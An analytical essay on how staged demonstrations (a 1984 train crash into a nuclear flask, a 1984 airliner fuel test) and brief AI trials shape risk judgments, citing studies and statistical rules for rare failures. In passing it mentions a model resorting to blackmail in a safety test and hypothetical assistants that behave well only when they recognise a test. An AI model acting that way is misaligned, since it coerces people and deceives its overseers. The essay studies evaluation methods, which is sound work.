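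The Board's engineers spent about four years on the problem and carried out more than a hundred tests. They dropped flasks built at one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half scale, then a full-size flask in March 1984. They also surveyed the routes the flasks travelled. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, put the programme's total cost at about £4 million. The engineers estimated that a crash as severe as the one they were about to stage would happen about once in 75,000 years.

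On 17 July 1984, on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, a driverless locomotive with three carriages ran into a flask at 100 miles per hour. The engineers had turned the joint between the flask's lid and body towards the train, put a valve in the train's path, and lined up the wheels and tow-hook to do the most damage to the lid bolts. Some 2,000 people watched from grandstands, and hundreds of millions saw the crash on television within a day.

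The collision almost completely destroyed the locomotive and threw the flask 55 metres. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020), the locomotive weighed 140 tons, and the pressure in the flask fell by 0.29 pounds per square inch (psi) from an initial 100 psi. Tso and colleagues note that the gauge could barely detect such a small change. If the pressure did fall, about half a litre of water had escaped, too little to matter as a source of radiation. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, who told the cameras straight afterwards that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything".

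The peak force on the flask in the train crash was 29 meganewtons, less than half the 75 meganewtons in the 9-metre drop in March. A locomotive crumples when it hits something, which softens the blow, while the surface in the official drop test doesn't give at all. Television viewers couldn't see this difference. To them the crash looked like the worst thing anyone could do to a flask, and few people would have bothered to watch the short drop that hit it harder.

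Blythe and colleagues took this as support for the official test, which seemed to cover any severe accident they could foresee on British railways. But a critic could use the same numbers to argue that the Board had chosen an easy test for its flask. The engineers had already crashed quarter-scale models and calculated the effects of the full-size crash, and the result broadly matched their predictions.

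A related objection is that the Board chose which accident to show. Its survey had identified other dangers, including tunnel mouths in bare rock and high bridges. Engineers visited 77 of the 937 bridges that the flasks crossed and found that 55 were more than 9 metres high. The highest was 50 metres. The crash also involved only one flask. Tso and colleagues explain that cracks behave differently in scale models than at full size, so protection against fracture depends on testing the steel and inspecting flasks for defects. If one flask in a thousand left the factory with a serious crack, crashing a train into a sound flask wouldn't reveal it.

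The Board had a reasonable answer to much of this. It had studied the other accidents and picked a high-speed train crash because that had the worst combination of likelihood and severity. The engineers put the chance of a flask falling more than 20 metres onto rock, as the second impact in an accident, at about one in 100 million per year. But the film showed none of this work. Viewers could see that a full-size flask had survived a fast train, but they learned very little about cracks or bridges.

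The Board then published a booklet called "The CEGB Proves its Point". Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, a post for the National Railway Museum, writes that the critics mostly fell silent, but by 1988 an engineering firm had written a report called "The Nuclear Trains" for a London campaign unit, and an MP asked about it in Parliament. The minister's reply, in Hansard (1988), relied on a public inquiry whose head had found no effective challenge to the official flask tests. The reply didn't mention the train crash. In 2006 Greenpeace was still commissioning reviews of the risks.

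### The airliner and the fuel

When a crash tears open an airliner's fuel tanks, the rushing air breaks the kerosene into a fine mist that can ignite as a fireball. The additive, a polymer called FM-9, makes the fuel break into larger drops, which are harder to light. Jet engines don't run well on the treated fuel, so a device called a degrader has to undo the additive's effect just before the fuel reaches each engine. An advisory committee to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought treated fuel could be the most important single improvement in protection against post-crash fires.

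On 1 December 1984 the FAA and NASA tested the technology on a Boeing 720 full of dummies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by remote control. It was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level and slide straight ahead into eight steel cutters, which would rip open the wings and release the fuel. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) compares the plan with what happened.

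| | Plan | Actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at first impact | 150 knots | About 150 knots |
| Rate of descent | 17 feet per second | 17 to 18 feet per second |
| First contact with the ground | At most 125 feet short of the target | About 410 feet short |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 15 feet | About 50 feet to the right |
| Direction of the nose | Within 1° of straight ahead | 13° to the left, increasing to about 40° during the slide |

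The pilot had drifted off line in the last few hundred feet and was still correcting when the left outer engine hit the ground. Because the aircraft was sliding partly sideways, one of the cutters went into an engine on the right wing and stopped it within a third of a turn. A tenth of a second later a fire started, fed at first by lubricating oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that had lost its protection in the degrader. Then the wing broke and poured treated fuel onto the flames. The turned engine also shielded the fire from the oncoming air, which kept the fuel close to the heat for longer. Other cutters sliced into the fuselage, and burning fuel ran into the cargo hold.

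Viewers saw an aircraft carrying fire-resistant fuel disappear into a fireball. Boing Boing (2020) presented the film as an illustration of why pilots dump fuel before an emergency landing, and wrote that "the fuel ignites". Anyone who knew only the purpose of the test could naturally have concluded that the fuel additive didn't work.

Specialists noticed that the fireball around the fuselage died down after about nine seconds, leaving the painted markings on the outside plainly visible, and that the fire that gutted the cabin came up through the floor from the cargo hold. In a later experiment, the FAA exposed a section of fuselage to burning kerosene and to burning treated fuel. The kerosene fire broke through the near side within two seconds, while the treated fuel fire hadn't done so when the test ended after twelve.

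Even the specialists disagreed about some of what they saw. At an FAA workshop the following year, the project engineer described a small pool of burning fuel on the left of the aircraft. The FAA's summary report calls it the major pool fire and estimates its area at 6,500 square feet. Even with the slower burning, smoke blacked out the front of the cabin about five seconds after the aircraft stopped, and the FAA's best estimate was that 23% to 25% of 113 people might have escaped. That estimate is rough because nobody had installed instruments to measure heat or poisonous gas.

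### Was it a fair test of the additive?

Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, calls the crash a setback for the additive's researchers, but adds that specialists generally considered it unrepresentative of the accidents in which the additive would help. The most detailed argument for this view is in the FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985). William Westfield, who managed fuel safety research at the agency, had reviewed American accidents from 1964 to 1983 that involved a post-crash fire. Of the 72 with enough information to classify, 13 resembled the staged crash as planned and none resembled it as it happened.

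The impact was survivable in 45 of the 72 accidents, and fire killed 347 people in those 45. Westfield expected that the additive would have worked in 36 of them, which accounted for 345 of the fire deaths. He concluded that treated fuel could have prevented all of those deaths.

That number is somewhat doubtful, because Westfield's agency had run the additive programme and he chose his criteria after seeing how the test went wrong. He also assumed that in any accident where the additive should have worked, it would have saved everyone who died in the fire. The review is better evidence that the California crash was unusual than that the additive would have saved 345 lives.

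Westfield's follow-up tests also turned up a new problem. His team mounted a small jet engine near a simulated wing and released treated fuel into the airflow. In one test, the engine's exhaust broke up the fuel so finely that it burned much like ordinary kerosene. Earlier researchers hadn't considered this possibility. The engineers didn't think it had contributed to the staged crash, but it could matter in a real one. The failed demonstration did lead to useful information about the additive, but only after engineers investigated why the aircraft had burned.

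The FAA stopped work on a rule to require the additive. Neal Blake, a senior FAA engineer, told the workshop that the fuel hadn't given enough protection in the crash to justify going ahead. The company that supplied the additive asked the agency not to let "the visual impact of the television films" outweigh a promising programme. A speaker from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas also urged the agency not to give up because of how people perceived the crash.

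The misleading film doesn't fully explain why the technology was abandoned. The airlines' trade association told the same workshop that several studies had found the additive would cost a few times more than its benefits were worth. Every 1% it added to the price of fuel would cost airlines about $100 million a year. The association also feared that treated fuel could make ordinary flights less safe. These objections would have remained even if the aircraft had slid straight into the cutters and never caught fire. According to the abstract of the FAA's final report on the programme, *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft*, the goal was achievable and there were no insurmountable technical problems, but the fuel needed more development and testing before airlines could use it.

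The case is only weak evidence that a vivid failure draws effort away from other dangers. The FAA did turn to other fire protection, and its administrator cited new rules on cabin materials and emergency lighting when he explained why work on the additive had stopped. But the agency had adopted its rules on fire-resistant seats and floor lighting on 26 November 1984, five days before the crash.

### Experiments and displays

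Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists reach agreement, distinguishes between an experiment and a display. In an experiment, specialists have to work out what the equipment did, and they can reasonably disagree about whether a bad result counts against the theory or the set-up. The meaning of a display seems plain to everyone. Its organisers have normally done their experimenting beforehand, so that the audience can look and draw the intended conclusion.

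The same event can be both an experiment and a display. Engineers with instruments on the flask used the train crash to compare a real collision with the official test. For the television audience it was a display, and Marshall spoke as though the result needed no interpretation. The airliner crash was riskier to treat as a display because the organisers had much less control over it. Viewers easily decided what the fire meant, but even specialists needed months of work to do so after the nose had turned and a cutter had hit the engine.

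In both cases, a visible result could end a dispute without answering the safety question behind it. After the flask survived, people were more inclined to accept a transport system whose safety also depended on inspections, routes and accident rates. The airliner's fire encouraged them to reject an additive that might have worked in more typical accidents. Bayes' rule helps explain why neither film should have changed people's minds much about these wider questions. A flask design prone to rare cracks would probably have produced the same pictures, and an additive that worked well in most crashes could have produced the same fireball in this one.

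It is uncertain how much the pictures changed people's minds. Garside's remark about silenced critics isn't survey evidence, and the people at the fuel workshop had technical and financial reasons for their views as well as memories of the film.

### Demonstrations as theatre

Like the organisers of the staged crashes, people who demonstrate computer systems have to decide what the audience will see. Wally Smith, who interviewed people with long experience of software demonstrations, describes them as a "theatre of use". The presenter acts out a situation in which someone uses the system, and the audience imagines it working in their own organisation. The performance can mislead the audience even if the presenter tells no outright lie. The presenter may simulate a function that doesn't exist yet, exaggerate one that does, or happen to follow a path through the software on which everything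 works.

Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, a journal issue about such events, use Smith's phrase and apply the idea to AI. Their main example is the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The issue's introduction calls the match a demonstration in the form of a competition. It had one advantage over most demonstrations, because Lee chose his own moves and was trying to beat the program. But a program's skill at Go, even against a strong opponent, is little evidence of its safety at other tasks.

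Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, explained how to build a good demonstration in a memo titled *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos* (Newell, 1975). He starts from the fact that a demonstration does several jobs at once. It can support a claim about what a system does, explain how the system works, show off the quality of a research group, entertain, and teach visitors the basics of the field. Only the first is close to what a safety reviewer needs.

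His most obvious advice is that demonstrations should work. The presenter should use a saved version of the system, test it thoroughly, try variations around the planned path, and restart it shortly before the visitor arrives. Each story should take only a few minutes, and something should always be happening. This is sensible advice for explaining a system, but it also removes most of the chances for a rare failure to appear, and a few minutes is too short for a delayed one.

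Newell also wanted demonstrations to look relaxed. He warned against strict timetables and calls of "Ready!" and "Stand-by", because they make getting the system to run look like a big deal. A casual manner gives the right impression if the system runs easily every day, but the visitor has no way to tell if it doesn't. His suggestion to let visitors operate part of the system themselves, with real choices, is more helpful to a reviewer. Visitors may still choose ordinary inputs, as many of the software testers did, but the presenter won't have chosen every one.

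He was strict about fakery but made some allowance for convenience. A demonstration could legitimately use a recording of an earlier run, or a partly artificial environment built around the program, as long as this was clearly disclosed in the demonstration itself. The same rule would apply to a scenario that AI researchers build to show policymakers a danger.

Newell also saw that most visitors don't know the field well enough to judge whether a result is impressive. He recommended showing them how it compared with the state of the art, and giving them a fact sheet with the qualifications that speakers tend to skip. At Old Dalby, people in the grandstands could have read on such a sheet that the drop in March had hit a flask more than twice as hard as the crash did, and that neither test could establish whether all the other flasks were free of cracks.

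## How seeing AI at work changes people's view of its risks

Newell could only guess what visitors concluded from a demonstration. Researchers can measure this by letting some people use a system, having others work without it, and then asking both groups the same questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several researchers have used this or similar methods to study people's reactions to AI.

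### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Everyone did three office tasks: improving a rude email full of mistakes, judging how persuasive two essays on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

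| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI or other technology will replace my job | 19.1% | 16.4% |
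| I will lose my job because others are better with technology | 9.2% | 9.4% |

The first four differences are statistically significant, while the two about jobs aren't. So using ChatGPT made people noticeably less worried about AI in general and didn't make them more worried about their own work.

Editing an email with ChatGPT provides almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity, because the program would have handled the email just as well whether or not later systems turn out to be dangerous. Yet the share of people who saw a serious threat was ten points lower in the group that used it. It looks a lot as if people treated a hidden danger as one that the trial would have revealed.

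This finding could have more innocent explanations, though. Some people may have had an exaggerated idea of AI from the news and corrected it once they saw what the tool was like. The questions about benefits and threats were also in the same block, so people who had just found ChatGPT useful may have answered all of them in the same positive mood. Since nobody knows how big the threat is, the people who used ChatGPT weren't necessarily less accurate.

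They also didn't become complacent about everything. Their support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and they placed themselves slightly further left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about other people losing work. If so, the trial made them think about a delayed harm they hadn't seen on the screen. But the researchers hadn't registered this explanation in advance. They had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology.

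The 2024 version of the paper reports the more positive attitudes, but the abstract of the version that a journal later accepted, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), doesn't mention them. The data are from mid-2023, and the University of St.Gallen cautions in *Does AI change what people expect from government* that people may feel their own jobs are at greater risk as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely.

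Regular use may affect people differently from a short trial. A bulletin from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, compares workers who use AI heavily with those who use it lightly, and concludes that familiarity doesn't make people more comfortable about AI's effect on jobs. But the workers were not assigned to heavy or light use, and those whose jobs are most exposed to AI may use it most.

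Reminders of risk seem to have a limited effect too. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of prompts that alert people to risks while they use a chatbot. After the week with the prompts, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct than they had before, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no similar drop. The prompts may not have caused the change, since the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

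### Working for an algorithm

In another experiment, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv followed more than 1,500 workers to compare how first-hand experience of AI and written information about it affected their views on using AI in government decisions (King's College London, *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, 2026).

The workers were all Americans on an online job platform. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a member of staff had. Some got the better-paid task they wanted and others didn't. In reality, everyone did the same work, rating the tone of eight comments by experts. Some people read mostly comments about the benefits of AI, others mostly comments about its harms, and the rest mostly comments about fashion.

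Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied with their assignment, and they put less effort into it. But it didn't change their opinion of AI in government, either straight after the task or several days later, even among those the algorithm had turned down for the better job. Reading comments about AI did change people's opinions. For example, those who had read about its benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to enforce building rules, and those who had read about its harms were 8 points less likely.

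The workers arguably reasoned better than the ChatGPT users by ignoring their experience, because how an algorithm hands out small jobs online is poor evidence of how well one would allocate food stamps. The results may differ because most of the ChatGPT users had found the tool useful, whereas the workers had only received a decision from an algorithm. Haslberger and colleagues asked their questions straight after the tasks, so their results don't show whether the change in attitudes lasted.

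However, written information doesn't always change minds. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, American adults who read about the rapid progress of AI models predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed.

### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Safety reviews often involve officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

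Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. But there was no statistically significant change in their views on any of the particular consequences they judged for 2025 to 2050, such as more surveillance, fewer jobs or a greater chance of war between major powers.

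The officials came to want more regulation without clearly changing their minds about what might go wrong. Such an official might ask for more safety checks with little idea of what to check for. More than half of them said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. But this is fairly weak evidence that their views on particular consequences stayed the same. Each official saw only some of the questions, and the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, so they could easily have missed modest changes.

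The surveys also can't isolate the effect of seeing ChatGPT. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used separate samples of officials, and the year between them included news stories, political argument and the release of several other AI systems. Using ChatGPT for half an hour made British adults less keen on limiting AI, while support for regulating it grew among American officials over that year. If contact with the technology had the same effect on both groups, something else must have outweighed it among the officials.

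### Stories and talks

Someone warning people about a danger that can't be demonstrated may have to tell a story about it. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested how much the style of the story matters. They wrote two short accounts each of biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, one about an individual victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia before and after each person read one account.

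Stories about an individual victim and stories that used statistics both increased concern. The victim stories increased it by 0.06 of a point more on the rating scale, a statistically significant but very small difference. About two thirds of that difference was associated with how vivid people found the story. We would expect a difference in this direction from the availability heuristic, but if 0.06 is typical, the choice between a victim and a statistic affects concern much less than whether people hear about the risk at all.

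The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one that wasn't based on a real news report. So a well-told story can make a failure vivid even if the failure has never happened, is extremely unlikely, or is something a presenter couldn't show.

A talk can also change people's views of a danger nobody has seen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard University that included no demonstration. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

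Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys both before and after. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
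|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew little about the topic also gained the most confidence in their answers. That would be worrying in a safety reviewer, because an hour of discussion is not enough reason to become much surer about something so hard to predict.

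This is weak evidence about cause and effect. The speaker co-wrote the paper, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The pattern by familiarity is even harder to interpret because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose opinions hadn't changed might have been more inclined to say they already knew the subject well.

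### Does one danger crowd out another?

Some people object that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a call in a *Nature* editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim about safety reviews is the reverse, that visible failures distract from hidden ones. Both claims assume that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying about one danger can leave less for others.

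*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated dangers such as human extinction, biased decisions and misinformation. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each harm. In the second, they instead rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

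The table shows the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading none. A dash means the experiment didn't include that measure.

| Rating | First (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
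| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only one result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests. It didn't appear again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of one of each kind. The other estimates suggest that reading about one danger made people, if anything, slightly more worried about both.

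The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses this result to argue that, as a general rule, we should assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support a rule that broad. Hoes is more careful, and told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

One reason for caution is that people can rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas a company has to divide a limited budget among them. If it has three engineers and assigns two to an embarrassing mistake in a demonstration, only one is left to look for hidden failures, however worried everyone is about both. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) mentions a similar gap in public opinion. Most people favour strong regulation of AI when asked about it, but the subject ranks low when they have to compare it with other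 issues. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings in their first two experiments, but their test of distraction relies on the ratings.

The experiments also tested how catastrophe headlines affect concern about present harms, whereas the worry about safety reviews is about how present harms affect concern about catastrophe. One group did read about present harms, but the published article doesn't give the effect on their concern about catastrophe. No participant watched a system fail. Still, the results make it less likely that people have only a limited amount of concern, so if visible failures draw effort away from hidden ones, limited time and money are the more likely reason.

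### Sceptics who saw it coming

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that demonstrations often fail to persuade the people who understand AI best. If researchers show a model resorting to blackmail in a test, for example, a well-informed sceptic can look at its training data and instructions and reply that the behaviour was predictable. The sceptic therefore sees no reason to become more worried.

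Bayes' rule partly supports the sceptic. Someone who was already 95% sure that the model would misbehave in that test, whether or not AI is dangerous in general, learns almost nothing when it does. But as Byrnes points out, behaviour that a person couldn't have predicted can still feel obvious in hindsight. To check for this, sceptics could write down what they expect before the demonstration. Those who were right could then fairly say they had learned nothing, a claim the others would find harder to make.

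Byrnes also suggests how the person giving the demonstration could reply. People doubt that AI is dangerous for different reasons. Some misjudge how algorithms behave, while others have too much faith in the people and institutions that will control them. A demonstration of a model's behaviour can correct only the first kind of mistake. A sceptic who predicted the result can take credit for the prediction, but may still be wrong about whether a company would switch off a profitable system that started to misbehave.

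Some of Byrnes's critics think the demonstrations so far have been too weak. One compared them to explaining the chemistry of a gun to someone who has never seen one, when shooting an apple off that person's hand would convince them. Byrnes agreed that some demonstrations would persuade some people. But a person who believes that nobody would be stupid enough to run a dangerous system, or that managers and governments would stop anyone who tried, could watch any number of staged failures without changing their mind.

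Another critic rejected the idea that sceptics can't be persuaded and described what would persuade them. It would count if a model trained only to predict text began to pursue some goal single-mindedly, but not if a model pursued a goal that someone had given it. This answer is useful because researchers can use it to decide which demonstration to attempt.

One critic objected to accepting warnings without a demonstration, because if raising the alarm brings political power with or without evidence, people have as much reason to raise false alarms as true ones. Byrnes answered that people should judge the arguments themselves, some of which are sound even though the evidence for them is indirect. The critic doubted that most people could do this with complicated arguments, and that doubt seems right to me. But safety reviewers have more time and training than most people, so it is reasonable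 to expect them to check an argument about a failure they can't see.

Byrnes was describing a debate, not reporting data. The Harvard survey loosely fits his argument, since none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. But they heard a talk, and had probably met most of its arguments before. If Byrnes is right, expertise should protect reviewers from being too alarmed by a frightening demonstration, though it wouldn't necessarily stop them from being too reassured by one that goes smoothly.

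### The missing experiment

None of these studies put safety reviewers in front of a working system and compared them with reviewers who only read about it. A brief search for an experiment that did this at random found none, although one may exist. Three existing studies contain useful parts of the design:

- In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people watched 48 short image sequences in which an AI system for trains highlighted the people it had detected, and rated its safety. The researchers had set the accuracy of the highlights, so they knew about every mistake on the screen.
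- For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), researchers randomly gave people one of two visual guides to the uses of facial recognition, and compared how they reasoned about the technology in messages to regulators.
- For *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people with hands-on experience of AI drew diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks, looked through past AI incidents, and then revised their diagrams if their approach had changed.

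Suppose researchers ask professional reviewers to judge a customer-service assistant. They tell every reviewer that about 10% of such assistants have a hidden flaw that makes them reveal a customer's address once in 50,000 conversations. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, watch a live session in which the assistant deals with ten customers. The other half read a complete transcript of the same session, so both groups have the same facts. Within each group, some reviewers get a session that goes smoothly, and others get one in which the assistant makes an embarrassing but harmless mistake, such as calling a customer by the wrong name.

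Afterwards, without prompting, the reviewers list every way they think the assistant could fail. They then estimate the chance that it has the hidden flaw, decide whether to approve it, and divide 100 hours of further testing among the possible problems.

Ten clean conversations are almost no evidence about a flaw that appears once in 50,000 conversations, so the right estimate is still about 10%. If reviewers who watched the smooth session estimate 4% on average and those who read the record estimate 9%, then watching misled the first group. If both groups estimate 4%, then evidence of success misleads reviewers whether they watch it or read it, and replacing demonstrations with documents wouldn't help much.

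The hours reviewers assign would show whether a visible failure draws effort away from hidden ones. Suppose they assign 40 hours to rare failures after a smooth session but only 25 after seeing the wrong name, while their estimate of the hidden flaw's risk stays at 10%. The visible mistake would then have reduced work on the hidden flaw without distorting their estimate of its risk. But with a fixed 100 hours, time spent on one problem has to come from another, so the researchers should also let some reviewers request extra hours to find out whether they would keep up the work on hidden failures if they could.

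The same design would work for a strategic flaw, provided the researchers told reviewers that some assistants behave well only when they recognise a test. For a delayed flaw, such as customers gradually becoming unable to manage their accounts without help, the researchers would change the description but keep the same questions.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. If individual estimates typically varied by about 15 percentage points, the researchers would need around 140 reviewers in each of the four groups, or about 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. They might have to begin with software testers or students, then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller number of people who approve AI systems for a living.

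## Rare failures that a clean trial does not contain

Ten clean conversations provide almost no evidence about a flaw that appears once in 50,000 conversations. A longer clean trial provides more, and a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after that trial.

Let p be the share of requests on which a system fails. A reviewer tries n requests, picked independently and at random from the kind that real users make. Each request goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer then looks for the failure rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening. With natural logarithms (ln), that gives:

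(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean requests, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the system fails on no more than about 3% of requests. If the failure rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such trials would be clean.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit it to Hanley, a Canadian statistician whose 1983 paper was titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* They recommend it for samples of more than 30. For 10 clean requests, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

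Many demonstrations don't meet the rule's conditions. If a presenter shows 100 flight bookings, those aren't 100 random requests, and the rule can't be used to estimate a limit on how often the system fails at other tasks. Nearly identical requests also aren't independent, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

### One failure in a million

The table applies the same arithmetic to three failure rates.

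| How often the system fails | Chance that 50 requests are clean | Chance that 10,000 requests are clean | Requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Expected failures in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 61% | Almost zero | 300 | 10 million |
| Once in 10,000 | 99.5% | 37% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Once in a million | 99.995% | 99% | 3 million | 1,000 |

A trial of 10,000 requests is far longer than any demonstration, but it would still miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time. If a reviewer thought there was a 10% chance that the system had this flaw, a clean trial should lower that to 9.9%. If the system does have the flaw, a billion requests would produce about 1,000 failures. A billion requests is a realistic number, because *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people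 send language models billions of requests a day.

Whether 1,000 failures in a billion are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. A thousand misspelled names would hardly matter, but a thousand wrong drug doses could kill people.

The rule's upper limit can overstate the risk if it is treated as an estimate of the failure rate. After 10,000 clean requests the limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests, 300 times as many as in the example. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious limits in later calculations can backfire. It recommends combining the clean trial with what else is known about the risk. For an AI system, that might include how often earlier versions failed.

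### Gambles people read about and gambles they try

Few people do this arithmetic when they try something out. Psychologists have studied what people do instead by comparing the choices they make from written odds with the choices they make from their own trials.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine. A doctor may know the same figure, but has probably given the vaccine many times without seeing a seizure. If personal experience makes rare events seem less important, the doctor and the parents may disagree even though they have the same facts.

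To test this, the researchers gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could click them as often as they liked. Each click showed one randomly drawn outcome. When they felt ready, they chose the gamble they wanted to play for real money.

One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by clicking. Only 25 students in each group faced this choice, but the difference between groups was statistically significant for five of the experiment's six choices and in the predicted direction for all six. People act as though rare events matter less when they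 have learned the odds by sampling than when they have read them, a pattern called the description-experience gap.

Students typically clicked about 15 times in total across the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicts. Small samples make this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance, they should see it twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more. The average is still two because a few people see it very often. Most safety reviews have only one trial to go on, and it is more likely to make a rare failure look too rare than too common.

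*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, the share of choices that gave due weight to a rare event differed by 9.7 percentage points between people who had sampled outcomes and people who had read a description of them. The gap was 13.4 points on a second measure, based on a standard theory of how people weigh probabilities.

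The gap depended heavily on the choice people faced. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost vanished on the first measure and shrank a good deal on the second. A reviewer often faces something like the safe-or-risky choice, because delaying a release has fairly predictable drawbacks, while going ahead means accepting a small chance of serious harm.

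Small samples were the main reason for the gap. People drew 20 times in the median case, and only 14 times when one option was safe. In 36% of cases they stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. If someone splits 14 draws evenly between two options and sees nothing bad in the seven from the risky one, its chance of a bad outcome could still plausibly be as high as 35%. Paying people according to their choices didn't significantly reduce the gap.

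Small samples can also make a decision look easier than it is by exaggerating the difference between the options. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs people experienced from two options differed by about 40%, while those in the written descriptions differed by 19%. A safety reviewer who compares two chatbots in an afternoon could likewise overestimate the difference between them.

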